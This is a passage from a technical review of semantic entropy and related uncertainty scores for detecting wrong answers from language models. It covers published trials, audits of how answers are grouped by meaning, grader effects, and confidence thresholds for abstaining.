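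These results support calibrating class probabilities against known cases, but they are weaker evidence about free-form answers. To check the full distribution, Dixon restricted the simulated task to three permitted replies and a category for everything else. A model that writes freely can spread an answer's probability over many more wordings, and OpenAI's service reveals only the most probable tokens at each step. Dixon treats the probability of the missing replies as unknown rather than zero.

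## Trials of semantic entropy as a detector of wrong answers

To flag answers that someone should check, many systems need only a score that is higher for wrong answers than for right ones, not a calibrated probability. Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy for this purpose in 2023, reasoning that a model is probably guessing if its answers change in meaning from one sample to the next. Researchers have since compared it with dozens of other scores. For surface-form competition, the most informative test compares entropy over meanings with entropy over strings, using the same sampled answers.

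### From ten answers to one score

The model answers the same question several times, usually ten, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. A program then groups the answers by meaning. It attaches the question to each answer and puts two answers in the same group only if an entailment model classifies each as implying the other. To save time, the program compares a new answer with just one member of each existing group. Finally, it adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy of the totals.

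Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times.

| Answer | Times sampled | Group |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 3 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 1 | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | 2 | Sydney |
| "It's Sydney" | 1 | Sydney |
| "Melbourne" | 1 | Melbourne |

The groups have 6, 3 and 1 of the ten samples, so

semantic entropy = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90 nats

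If every string counted separately, the entropy would be 1.70 nats, and nearly half of it would come from differences in wording. With ten samples, the score ranges from 0, when all the answers agree, to 2.30, when no two agree.

### Probabilities, counts and length

Counting samples in this way gives the "discrete" version of semantic entropy. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for models such as GPT-4, whose token probabilities were not available at the time. The standard version weights each sampled answer by its string probability, then rescales the group totals to sum to one.

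The extra information can bring surface-form competition back, because a sample contains only some of a group's wordings. Suppose a model is evenly divided between two answers. It always gives the first as the same one-token string, with probability 0.5, and it spreads the second over 100 ten-token sentences with probability 0.005 each. A typical sample of ten outputs contains the first answer five times and five different sentences for the second. The next table adds up the weights of all ten outputs, following the formula in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025).

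| Weight of each sample | Share of first answer | Share of second answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (counting) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| String probability | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

In an extreme case, weighting by string probability makes an evenly divided model look almost certain. The distortion seems smaller in real models, since McCabe and colleagues found that weighting and counting gave nearly identical group shares on average.

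Length normalisation replaces a string's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which raises the value for each ten-token sentence in the example from 0.005 to 0.59. Here this happens to cancel the penalty for varied wording almost exactly, but that isn't guaranteed. The normalised values are no longer probabilities, and a group's total could exceed one without rescaling. Farquhar and colleagues use length normalisation but concede that it has little theoretical justification. In effect, it assumes that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones.

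The formula for the last step also changed between the two papers. The version Kuhn and colleagues printed in 2023 averages −ln P over the groups without weighting them by size. For the Canberra example, that gives 1.34 instead of 0.90, because the single "Melbourne" answer counts as much as the six answers in the Canberra group. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by OATML, the Oxford group behind both papers, reports that weighting gave much better results.

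### The trials of 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues tested Meta's OPT models, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, which the models answered without a reference passage, and CoQA, which supplies a passage with each conversation. For the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting only the number of groups of answers with the same meaning gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, ten sampled answers formed an average of 1.9 groups when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong.

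These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and OATML later found token-handling bugs that had made the results much worse.

Farquhar and colleagues ran a larger trial, which *Nature* published in June 2024. They tested six instruction-tuned models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took 400 test questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD, BioASQ (life sciences) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). They asked for full-sentence answers and withheld the supporting passages, because the models made too few mistakes when given them.

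For each question they drew ten samples, which GPT-3.5 sorted by meaning. They also drew one answer at a low temperature, which makes the model favour its most probable tokens. GPT-4 graded that answer against the reference, and each score had to predict the grade. These are the average AUROCs over the 30 combinations of model and dataset:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
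| P(True), with solved examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.687 |

The discrete version did about as well as the standard one. At an AUROC of 0.790, semantic entropy still misranks about 21% of pairs containing one right and one wrong answer.

One question asked which sector of construction covers refineries, power plants and mills. LLaMA 2 70B gave the same answer, the industrial sector, in several different wordings. Entropy without grouping marked the answer as a probable error, but semantic entropy did not.

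The researchers also adapted the method to paragraphs, using biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 little-known people. GPT-4 split the biographies into 150 claims, 45 of them false, and for each claim wrote questions that the claim would answer. It then answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the semantic entropy over each claim's questions. This average detected false claims better than two methods of asking GPT-4 whether a claim was true, although one of these, P(True), gave slightly higher accuracy once the system rejected more than about 20% of claims. The researchers could not compare the method with ungrouped entropy because GPT-4's probabilities were hidden, so this experiment cannot show how much the grouping contributed.

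### How much grouping adds

In Farquhar and colleagues' *Nature* trial, grouping raised the average AUROC by 0.099. Two later papers that also report results for entropy with and without grouping found smaller gains. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Falcon Mamba models on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SVAMP. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) used the same five datasets as the *Nature* trial but asked for brief answers. The table averages their results by type of answer or by model.

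| Trial | Answers | Without grouping | With grouping | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Sentences | 0.691 | 0.790 | 0.099 |
| Aichberger and colleagues, length-normalised | Sentences | 0.563 | 0.591 | 0.028 |
| Aichberger and colleagues, length-normalised | Phrases | 0.752 | 0.759 | 0.007 |
| Aichberger and colleagues, not normalised | Sentences | 0.563 | 0.574 | 0.011 |
| Aichberger and colleagues, not normalised | Phrases | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.013 |
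| Raveendran and colleagues, Falcon 7B | Phrases | 0.695 | 0.740 | 0.046 |
| Raveendran and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | Phrases | 0.784 | 0.815 | 0.031 |

Grouping helped in every row, which is good evidence that variation in wording makes plain entropy a worse detector of errors. The size of the benefit is much less certain. If paraphrase were the only factor, grouping should help more for sentences than for phrases, because sentences can be worded in more ways. The length-normalised results of Aichberger and colleagues fit this prediction, but their other results do not. Results on individual datasets also vary a lot. For Falcon 7B, grouping raised the AUROC by 0.176 on BioASQ and lowered it by 0.034 on SVAMP.

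The two trials' results for sentence answers differ by more than any effect of grouping. Semantic entropy scored 0.790 in one trial and barely beat chance in the other, although the second trial followed the first's set-up for sentence answers. The trials used different models and graders, and either difference could explain the gap.

### One answer instead of ten

Aichberger and colleagues asked whether detecting errors requires several samples at all. Their argument starts from how we penalize a forecast. If the penalty is −log of the probability given to the actual outcome, the expected penalty is the entropy. If the penalty is one point whenever the outcome is not the one the forecaster thought most likely, the expected penalty is

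1 − P(most likely outcome)

When applied to strings, this second rule gives a score that depends only on the model's most probable answer. Finding that string exactly would require searching an enormous number of strings, so the researchers approximate it by letting the model pick its most probable token at each step, then take −log of the resulting string's probability. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) gives the same approximation, along with perplexity, its length-normalised counterpart.

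This score ignores paraphrase completely, yet it had the highest average AUROC over 18 combinations of model, answer style and grader.

| Score | Samples | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over strings | 10 | 0.677 |
| Entropy over strings, length-normalised | 10 | 0.689 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.690 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 10 | 0.703 |
| Semantic entropy, counting only | 10 | 0.707 |
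| Probability of one string | 1 | 0.721 |

It came first in 13 of the 18 combinations, and in five of those its lead over the best sampling method was statistically significant. It also takes little computation, whereas OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much as an ordinary answer.

The result seriously challenges semantic entropy as a practical tool, but it is weaker evidence against grouping paraphrases by meaning. The single-string score may perform better, despite what it loses by ignoring paraphrase, because a model's probability for one string is exact, while an entropy from ten samples is a noisy estimate. A cleaner test would compare the probability of the top string with that of the top meaning class. Aichberger and colleagues define the latter as "maximum cluster probability" but leave its study to future work.

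### Comparisons of many scores

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 scores on four tasks: staying faithful to supplied documents, answering short factual questions, writing long factual answers, and refusing questions about things that do not exist. One dataset came with human annotations of replies from six older models, and the study used only the replies from the three small open-weight models, which have 7 or 13 billion parameters.

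No score was reliable on every task. For a given model, the ranking of the scores on one task hardly agreed with the ranking on another (an average Kendall's τ of 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement). String probability and the number of tokens in the reply were among the seven scores with the highest average AUROC, but semantic entropy was not. For Llama 2 13B on the document task, reply length was the best predictor, with an AUROC of 0.75, because longer replies more often contained something unsupported. Two of the four tasks involve long replies, which can contain many claims and are hard to group by meaning, so the results are weaker evidence about semantic entropy on short questions.

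People who propose a new score usually compare it with semantic entropy, and their results for semantic entropy vary widely. In *Inv-Entropy*, Song, Ji and colleagues (2025) rewrite the question and measure how the answers change. In their tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TriviaQA and between 0.52 and 0.68 across five datasets. Raveendran and colleagues measured 0.79 and 0.78 on TriviaQA with two much smaller models.

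Raveendran and colleagues' own method, from November 2026, replaces the entailment model with an encoder that turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. A clustering program then groups the answers. The method had the best or joint-best AUROC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, but often by small margins, such as 0.834 to 0.831 for Falcon 7B on BioASQ. The researchers also tuned two clustering thresholds for each combination to maximize AUROC on labelled answers, whereas standard semantic entropy needs no labels. The results support their more modest conclusion that the entailment model can be replaced.

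The new method can mishandle paraphrases. As the researchers describe it, the program puts all ten answers in one group only if their encodings are practically identical, and otherwise tries two or more groups. A model that gives one answer in two wordings could therefore score above zero, the error that grouping should prevent.

### Meanings that ten samples miss

Ten samples often miss a rare answer. If a meaning class has a probability of 0.05, the chance that it never appears is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Entropy computed from the observed classes therefore tends to be too low, as McCabe and colleagues confirmed in 2025.

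Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. McCabe and colleagues borrowed one of their solutions, which uses the number of species seen exactly once. If n samples form k groups, and f₁ of those groups contain a single answer, the estimated total number of meanings, or "semantic alphabet size", is

estimated meanings = k × n / (n − f₁)

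The Canberra example has three groups, one of which contains a single answer, so the estimate is 3 × 10/9, or about 3.3. The formula divides by zero when all ten answers differ in meaning, and it returns k when no answer is alone in its group. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate, based on the entailment model's scores for whether the two answers in each pair imply each other.

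To correct the entropy, they divide k by the estimated number of meanings to get the coverage C, then compute

corrected entropy = −Σ C·p·ln(C·p) / [1 − (1 − C·p)ⁿ]

where p is a group's share of the samples. Multiplying by C leaves some probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with probability C·p appears at least once in n samples, so dividing by it gives rare meanings more weight. With C = 0.9, the Canberra entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.06 nats.

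The researchers tested their correction on five instruction-tuned models and four datasets, treating semantic entropy from 100 samples as the true value. It had the smallest error of the three count-based methods in all 20 combinations. For Gemma 3 12B on BioASQ, it reduced the mean squared error from 1.79 to 0.69, or the typical error from about 1.3 nats to 0.8. An error of 0.8 nats is still large for a score that cannot exceed 2.3 without correction.

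The correction also made semantic entropy better at detecting wrong answers, but the estimated number of meanings did even better as a score on its own. McCabe and colleagues assumed the groups were correct. If a program wrongly splits paraphrases into separate groups, the entropy is too high even before the correction, which can raise it further.

### Errors by the grader

An AUROC also depends on how answers are graded. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 61 relied on automatic grading. Only 14 of those 61 had checked the grader against human judgments.

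In October 2026 they reported what this can do to a comparison. People graded the answers of four small models to questions from TriviaQA and AmbigQA, a set that includes ambiguous questions. The researchers ranked seven uncertainty scores by AUROC using the human grades, then repeated the ranking with many automatic graders. They sorted the graders into good, medium and poor by how well they matched the human grades. These are three of the seven scores for Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA:

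| Score | AUROC, human grades | Rank, human grades | Average rank, good graders | Average rank, poor graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of samples that do not contradict the answer | 0.82 | 1 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| Length-normalised string probability | 0.72 | 4 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Entropy over strings | 0.67 | 7 | 6.0 | 1.3 |

Poor graders nearly reversed the ranking of the methods, probably because of surface wording. Exact-match graders reject correct answers most often when an answer has many possible wordings. Entropy over strings is also high in these cases, so it seems to detect wrong answers when it is actually predicting the grader's mistakes. A trial with such a grader could wrongly suggest that grouping answers by meaning makes detection worse.

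Under human grading, entropy over strings ranked last in nine of the 12 combinations of model and question set. Semantic entropy never ranked first or last. Each combination had only 100 graded answers, so small differences between scores are unreliable, but entropy over strings consistently performed poorly.

The grader may have affected the earlier trials too. Kuhn and colleagues marked an answer correct if it shared a long enough sequence of words with the reference, and Ilia and Aziz rated a grader with the same rule and threshold as medium on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Aichberger and colleagues graded their short answers twice, once by word overlap and once with a language model, which is the better kind of grader. The average AUROC of the single-string score was 0.826 with word overlap and 0.720 with the language model, and its lead over count-based semantic entropy shrank from 0.019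 to about 0.01.

Language-model graders seem safer than word matching. When Agnimo and colleagues replaced one language-model grader with another, their comparisons of scores stayed stable. But Ilia and Aziz found that graders with similar overall accuracy could produce different rankings, because the rankings depend on which answers a grader misjudges. They recommend checking a grader against human grades within the comparison itself, and found that fairly few human grades were enough to tell good graders from bad.

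### Wrong answers that never vary

Semantic entropy detects inconsistency, so it can only catch errors that vary between samples. Farquhar and colleagues call these "confabulations", meaning answers that are wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the correct form of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes another form, KRAS G12D. If it had named G12D every time, the semantic entropy would have been zero.

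Answers can also differ in meaning and all be correct. Ten correct answers to "Name a river in France" may name ten different rivers, which produces the highest possible semantic entropy. McCabe and colleagues built a small dataset of such questions, one of which has 722 acceptable answers.

Semantic entropy can have a good AUROC without being calibrated. Its score is in nats, and a value of 0.90 does not correspond to any particular chance of error. A developer could use graded answers to estimate the error rate at each level of entropy, but the estimates might not hold for other questions or another model.

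Kuhn and colleagues chose AUROC over calibration measures because they saw no practical way to find the total probability of every wording of the correct answer. Nakkiran and colleagues later avoided this problem by using semantic confidence, the most common meaning's share of the samples. Entropy cannot replace that share. If ten answers split six to four between two meanings, the entropy is 0.67 nats. If six share a meaning and the other four all differ, it is 1.23 nats, although the most common meaning has 60% of the samples in both cases.

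## Audits of methods that group answers by meaning

Semantic entropy and semantic confidence both depend on a program that decides which answers mean the same thing. The program can split one meaning into several groups or merge different meanings into one group. Audit results range from over 95% accuracy on short answers to almost no useful grouping of computer code.

### Splitting and merging

When a program puts answers with the same meaning into separate groups, surface-form competition remains, because the answer's probability is still divided among those groups. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France ten times and replies "Paris" five times, "The capital city of France is indeed Paris" three times and "Lyon" twice. Paris is the answer in 80% of the replies. If the program doesn't group the long reply with the short one, it reports a confidence of 50%, and the semantic entropy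 rises from 0.50 to 1.03 nats.

Merging answers that differ in meaning creates false confidence. Suppose five replies are "Paris", four are "Rome" and one is "London", and the grouping program puts Paris and Rome in one group. Confidence rises from 50% to 90%, and entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.33 nats. A correct program would report the same values if the four "Rome" replies had instead been "It's Paris". A system that answers whenever confidence reaches 80% would answer this question when it should have abstained.

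The groups can also depend on the order of the answers, because the usual program compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group. Suppose it treats "Bush" as equivalent to both "George H. W. Bush" and "George W. Bush", but treats the two full names as different. If "Bush" comes first, all three answers end up in one group. If "George H. W. Bush" comes first, "George W. Bush" gets its own group. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged this weakness but noticed no problem when they inspected the groups.

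### Audits of ordinary answers

Kuhn and colleagues (2023) hand-labelled 300 samples for each of two datasets, judging whether a 13-billion-parameter model's answers meant the same thing. Their entailment model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA (their appendix gives 95.3%). With 300 samples, the TriviaQA figure could be off by about three points either way.

These percentages do not show how many errors were splits and how many were merges. They also understate the effect on groups, because forming a group takes several decisions. Suppose ten answers mean the same thing but are all worded differently, and the program has a 7.3% chance of rejecting each match. The chance that it accepts all nine matches with the first answer is 0.927⁹, or about 51%, so it would split the answers for about half of such questions. This estimate is too high for short answers, many of which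 are identical strings.

The accuracy of grouping also depends on how the model samples its answers. At a temperature of 1.5, Kuhn and colleagues checked 100 grouping decisions and found only 61% correct. Many of the answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage supplied with the question. On CoQA at high temperatures, length-normalised entropy without grouping detected errors better than semantic entropy did.

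In 2025 McCabe and colleagues compared how the entailment model and GPT-4o-mini group answers by meaning with how a person groups them. Their dataset had 131 questions generated by GPT-4 Turbo, each with several right answers, such as a request to name a piece by Beethoven. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and one person sorted the answers by meaning. On questions where the person found several meanings, the entailment model agreed with the person on 85% of pairs of answers, and GPT-4o-mini agreed on 84%.

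On other questions, all 100 answers meant the same, so any disagreement was a split. The entailment model put 89% of the answer pairs in the same group, and GPT-4o-mini put 80% together. Normalized mutual information gives an estimate of how many questions had splits. Under the usual convention, each of these questions scores 1 if the program makes a single group and 0 if it makes more. The entailment model averaged 0.61, which implies that it split the answers on about 39% of the questions. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.71, which implies that it split the answers on fewer questions, although it separated more pairs overall. A program is less likely to make a split among ten answers than among 100.

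### Pairs chosen to expose errors

In September 2026 Hoche and colleagues argued that the main weakness of semantic uncertainty methods is how they compare answers. They noted that most earlier work had tried to improve the formula that turns these comparisons into a score. To test the comparisons directly, they built sets of answer pairs from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without supporting passages.

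They tested three ways of comparing answers, along with an encoder they had trained for the purpose. An encoder turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is close to 1 when the encoder represents the answers as nearly the same. For the entailment model, the score is the average, over both directions, of the probability that one answer implies the other.

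| Pairs | Same answer? | Existing method | Its average score | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest correct answers | Yes | Entailment model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare reference answer | Yes | Entailment model | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Full sentence and bare reference answer | Yes | General sentence encoder | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | No | General sentence encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
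| Right and wrong answers with the same last four words | No | Llama's internal state | 0.87 | 0.35 |

Each set had 1,000 pairs, except the one with matching endings, which had 491 because such pairs are rare.

In one pair of answers, the short one was "Charles Darwin" and the long one also named the book and its publication date. Hoche and colleagues attribute the pair's low score of 0.29 to these extra details, which the short answer does not imply. But the details cannot fully explain the score, because the long answer does imply the short one, and a model that judged that direction perfectly would average at least 0.5 across the two directions.

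The general sentence encoder gave contradictory answers an average similarity of 0.91 and matching ones only 0.36, so no threshold would sort these pairs correctly. Its scores reflect a text's topic and form, which barely change when "Alfred Wallace" replaces "Charles Darwin". The trained encoder's averages all fall on the correct side of the researchers' threshold of 0.5, though 0.57 and 0.45 are close to it. The test also favours the trained encoder, because the pairs came from the same dataset and process as its training data.

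### Why the audits disagree

The accuracy of 92.7% and the average score of 0.29 come from different kinds of answer pairs, so they may not conflict, even though Hoche and colleagues used a larger entailment model from the same family as the one in the 2023 audit. Kuhn and colleagues labelled ordinary output, and their TriviaQA prompts included ten solved examples with very short answers. Lamb and colleagues, who estimated an accuracy of 94%, also checked ordinary short answers. Hoche and colleagues deliberately chose the shortest and longest of up to 20 correct answers from a model that was free to write at any length.

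Both results can be true of one program. If such extreme pairs make up 10% of ordinary output, and the program is right on 30% of them and 98% of the rest, its overall accuracy is about 91%. A developer whose system writes answers of very different lengths would see an error rate far above 9%.

The numbers also measure different things, since an average probability of 0.29 does not mean that 29% of decisions were correct. Every short-and-long pair matched in meaning, so the test could reveal equivalent answers wrongly split but not different answers wrongly merged. Hoche and colleagues give no entailment score for contradictory pairs, on which the model may have done well.

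The audits may also differ in what counts as the same meaning. An answer that adds a publication date is not equivalent to "Charles Darwin" under the two-way entailment rule, so the entailment model was partly right to separate them. Hoche and colleagues count the two as equivalent because they give the same answer to the question. Their rule fits error detection better if the question didn't ask for the date, but grouping answers only by the author's name will hide a wrong date.

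### An encoder trained on right and wrong answers

To train their encoder, Hoche and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer 3,160 NQ-Open questions ten times each. A second language model marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference. The researchers kept the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one. From each they drew two right answers, a and p, and a wrong answer, n, and trained the encoder to reduce

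loss = max(0, sim(a, n) − sim(a, p) + 0.2)

where sim is cosine similarity. The loss reaches zero when the two right answers are more similar to each other than a is to the wrong answer, by a margin of at least 0.2. Since n answers the same question, it usually shares the topic and much of the wording, so the encoder has to focus on the words that give the answer. It also reads the question along with each answer.

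The researchers then substituted this encoder into seven existing uncertainty scores. They tested three text models and three models that also accept images, each on three datasets not used in training. The encoder improved AUROC in 120 of 126 comparisons. The average AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726, and the best score with the new encoder averaged 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. Comparing 20 answers took about 0.03 seconds instead of more than a second, because the encoder processes each answer once, while the entailment model processes them in pairs.

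The gain may be smaller for systems that ask for short answers. Hoche and colleagues put no limit on the length or form of answers, which gave the entailment model many more chances to put answers with the same meaning in separate groups. With that model, semantic entropy averaged 0.577 on TriviaQA, and for Phi-3.5-mini it scored 0.458, worse than guessing. Raveendran and colleagues measured 0.79 and 0.78 on the same dataset with brief answers.

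Most of the benefit came from training with wrong answers to the same question. These are the average AUROCs for the best-performing score under different training conditions:

| Training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers to the same question | 0.759 |
| The same, but without showing the encoder the question | 0.742 |
| Answers to different questions in place of wrong answers | 0.705 |
| No training | 0.679 |
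| Pairs of right answers only | 0.650 |

The similarity threshold for grouping two answers also matters. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 increased the count-based version of semantic entropy from 0.724 to 0.751. Lowering it to 0.3, which merges many more answers, reduced the figure to 0.656. The researchers kept 0.5 for the main results to avoid tuning the method on the test data.

The encoder can also reduce the effect of wording on a score that uses a single answer. Hoche and colleagues weighted the model's uncertainty at each token by how much that token contributed to the encoder's output. In 232 correct TriviaQA answers, the most heavily weighted token was part of the actual answer 72% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a token chosen at random. The weighting raised the average AUROC from 0.640 to 0.678, but lowered AUROC for all three text models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining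 facts. These were three of the six comparisons in which the new encoder did worse.

### Treating all correct answers as one class

The training method assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. This is true for "Who wrote *On the Origin of Species*?" but not for a request to name a piece by Beethoven. "Für Elise" and the "Moonlight" sonata are both correct answers, so training would teach the encoder to treat them as equivalent.

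Whether this is a mistake depends on the purpose of the score. If a model names ten different pieces and all are by Beethoven, putting them in one group correctly indicates that the answer is probably right. But the group's share of the samples no longer measures semantic confidence, because it is closer to the probability that the model says something correct than to the probability of any one answer.

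The encoder might also learn to recognize true answers instead of matching ones. Its training data never included two wrong answers as a matching pair, so it might fail to group repetitions of the same error. Hoche and colleagues reply that it learns only from similarities between answers and never receives a label as input. In their example, two sentences naming Paris as the capital of France have a similarity of 0.975, and two naming Madrid have a similarity of 0.980. One question is weak evidence, and a fuller test would use many paraphrased wrong answers. McCabe and colleagues' dataset would also help check whether the encoder merges different correct answers.

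### When grouping makes detection worse

Grouping answers by meaning can make confidence measures worse when the answers are already short and uniform. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and NQ-Open. The main experiments treated two answers as equal if they matched exactly after removing differences in capitalization, punctuation and articles. Also accepting pairs that an entailment model classified as equivalent lowered AUROC by 1.1 to 2.6 points for every method based on agreement between answers. For semantic entropy with ten samples, AUROC fell from 0.822 to 0.807.

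The entailment model accepted 9,812 pairs, and Chejarla checked a random 200 of them:

| Verdict | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 175 | "yale" and "yale university" |
| Debatable | 9 | |
| Clearly wrong | 16 | "kiwano" and "kiwi" |

In ten of the 16 clear errors, the program merged different short names from TriviaQA, such as "bagpuss" and "casper". The estimated error rate is 8%, with a plausible range of about 5% to 13%. Only one person judged the pairs. The entailment model was smaller than the one in the 2023 audit, and a larger model might make fewer of these mistakes. The audit covered only merged pairs, so it does not measure how many paraphrases the program failed to merge.

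Chejarla did not test whether the wrong merges caused the drop in AUROC. The grading, which relied on lists of accepted names, could also have caused it. The results of Ilia and Aziz suggest that a grader can make grouping look harmful by rejecting unusual wordings, even when every merge is right.

The trial by McCabe and colleagues also suggests that grouping does not always help. Entropy over strings ranked third or fourth among 11 scores, while standard semantic entropy ranked seventh or lower. The answers were sentence-length, so short answers cannot explain that result.

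### Computer programs as answers

Entailment models learn from ordinary sentences and are poor at judging whether two programs do the same thing. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested five OpenAI and Google models on 1,711 programming problems in Python, Java and SQL, and collected 11 answers to each problem. On Python and SQL, the entailment model put all 11 answers in one group for more than 80% of problems.

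When the method merges all answers to a problem into a single group, the entropy is zero whether the code is right or wrong, so the score cannot rank such problems. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.58 in every combination of model and language except one, where it was 0.74.

Bouchard and colleagues kept the entropy formula but replaced the entailment model with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged whether two pieces of code would produce the same outputs. AUROC rose to 0.83–0.86 on Python, 0.67–0.84 on SQL, and 0.63–0.70 on Java. The original failure therefore came from the method of comparing code, and Hoche and colleagues argue the same about ordinary answers.

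Code also allows an audit that does not depend on a person's opinion, because researchers can run it. Bouchard and colleagues checked the groups for their most and least accurate models:

| Language and model | Groups with matching results | Answers wrongly split off |
|---|---|---|
| Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 10.3% |
| Python, GPT-4o-mini | 96.1% | 17.9% |
| SQL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | up to 45.1% |
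| SQL, GPT-4o-mini | 93.1% | up to 42.4% |

The first column of percentages covers groups with at least two answers. For Python, the researchers compared the programs' outputs. For SQL, they knew only whether each query passed the tests. Two queries can fail for different reasons, so some groups with matching results may still contain a wrong merge. Python programs with matching outputs may also differ on untested inputs. For the same reason, some apparent splits may be correct.

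The judge therefore made many more splits than merges, at least on SQL. Bouchard and colleagues consider splits less dangerous, because they make a system too cautious instead of too confident. The score still ranked answers well, but its entropy values would overstate how uncertain the models were.

They also tested the effect of order by shuffling the answers to 100 problems ten times. AUROC typically varied by two to four points. Even a score that does not depend on order varied by two to six points, because the judge did not always give the same verdict on the same pair. Order probably added little variation beyond that caused by the judge's inconsistency.

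### Similarity without fixed groups

Some methods avoid deciding whether two answers are the same and use the degree of similarity instead. One of them arranges the similarities between all n answers in a table, or matrix, and computes

uncertainty = −Σ (λᵢ / n) ln(λᵢ / n)

where the λᵢ are the matrix's eigenvalues, numbers that show how the answers spread over separate directions of meaning. If answers have a similarity of 1 within groups and 0 between them, the nonzero eigenvalues are the group sizes. The formula then gives the same result as semantic entropy based on counting.

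Its advantage appears in borderline cases. For two answers with similarity r, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r.

| Similarity | Two answers grouped at a threshold of 0.5 | Soft score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 0.51 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A tiny change in similarity near the threshold switches the grouped score between its lowest and highest values but barely affects the soft score. Soft scores can also give partial credit to related answers, such as "March 1921" and "15 March 1921".

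Kernel language entropy, another soft method, treats the answers as a network with stronger links between answers that an entailment model considers closer in meaning. It then measures how far the network is from forming one tight cluster. Hoche and colleagues tested both soft methods with existing comparisons and with their trained encoder:

| Score | Existing comparison | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
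| Semantic entropy | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Kernel language entropy, better version | 0.682 | 0.756 |
| Eigenvalue score | 0.679 | 0.759 |

The soft scores were more accurate with both kinds of comparison, but the trained encoder reduced their advantage from about 0.07 to 0.03. Avoiding fixed groups seems to matter most when the comparisons are poor. McCabe and colleagues also ranked kernel language entropy among the top three of their 11 scores, well above semantic entropy.

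Soft scores still depend on the quality of the similarities. If an encoder gives two contradictory answers a similarity of 0.91, the eigenvalue score is 0.18 nats instead of 0.69. A third method, semantic nearest neighbour entropy, can make the score depend on wording again. McCabe and colleagues ran it with the similarity measure that its developers found best, which counts shared sequences of words, so two paraphrases with few words in common look like different answers.

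Like entropy, soft scores do not give a class probability. They also do not define classes, so there is no class whose share of the samples could serve as the confidence in an answer. A developer who wants a system to answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right must either fit a soft score to past results or decide which answers count as the same.

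## Tests of answering or abstaining at a confidence threshold

A system should answer a question only if its answer is likely enough to be right, given the harm a wrong one would do. The minimum acceptable probability is the confidence threshold. If a score misstates the probability of an answer, the system can wrongly answer or wrongly abstain.

### Deriving the threshold from the cost of an error

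Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, answering earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so t is the confidence above which answering has a better expected score than abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proposed stating this rule in the instructions of ordinary benchmarks. Most benchmarks in effect set t to zero, so a guess can gain points but never lose any. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, only one gave any credit for "I don't know".

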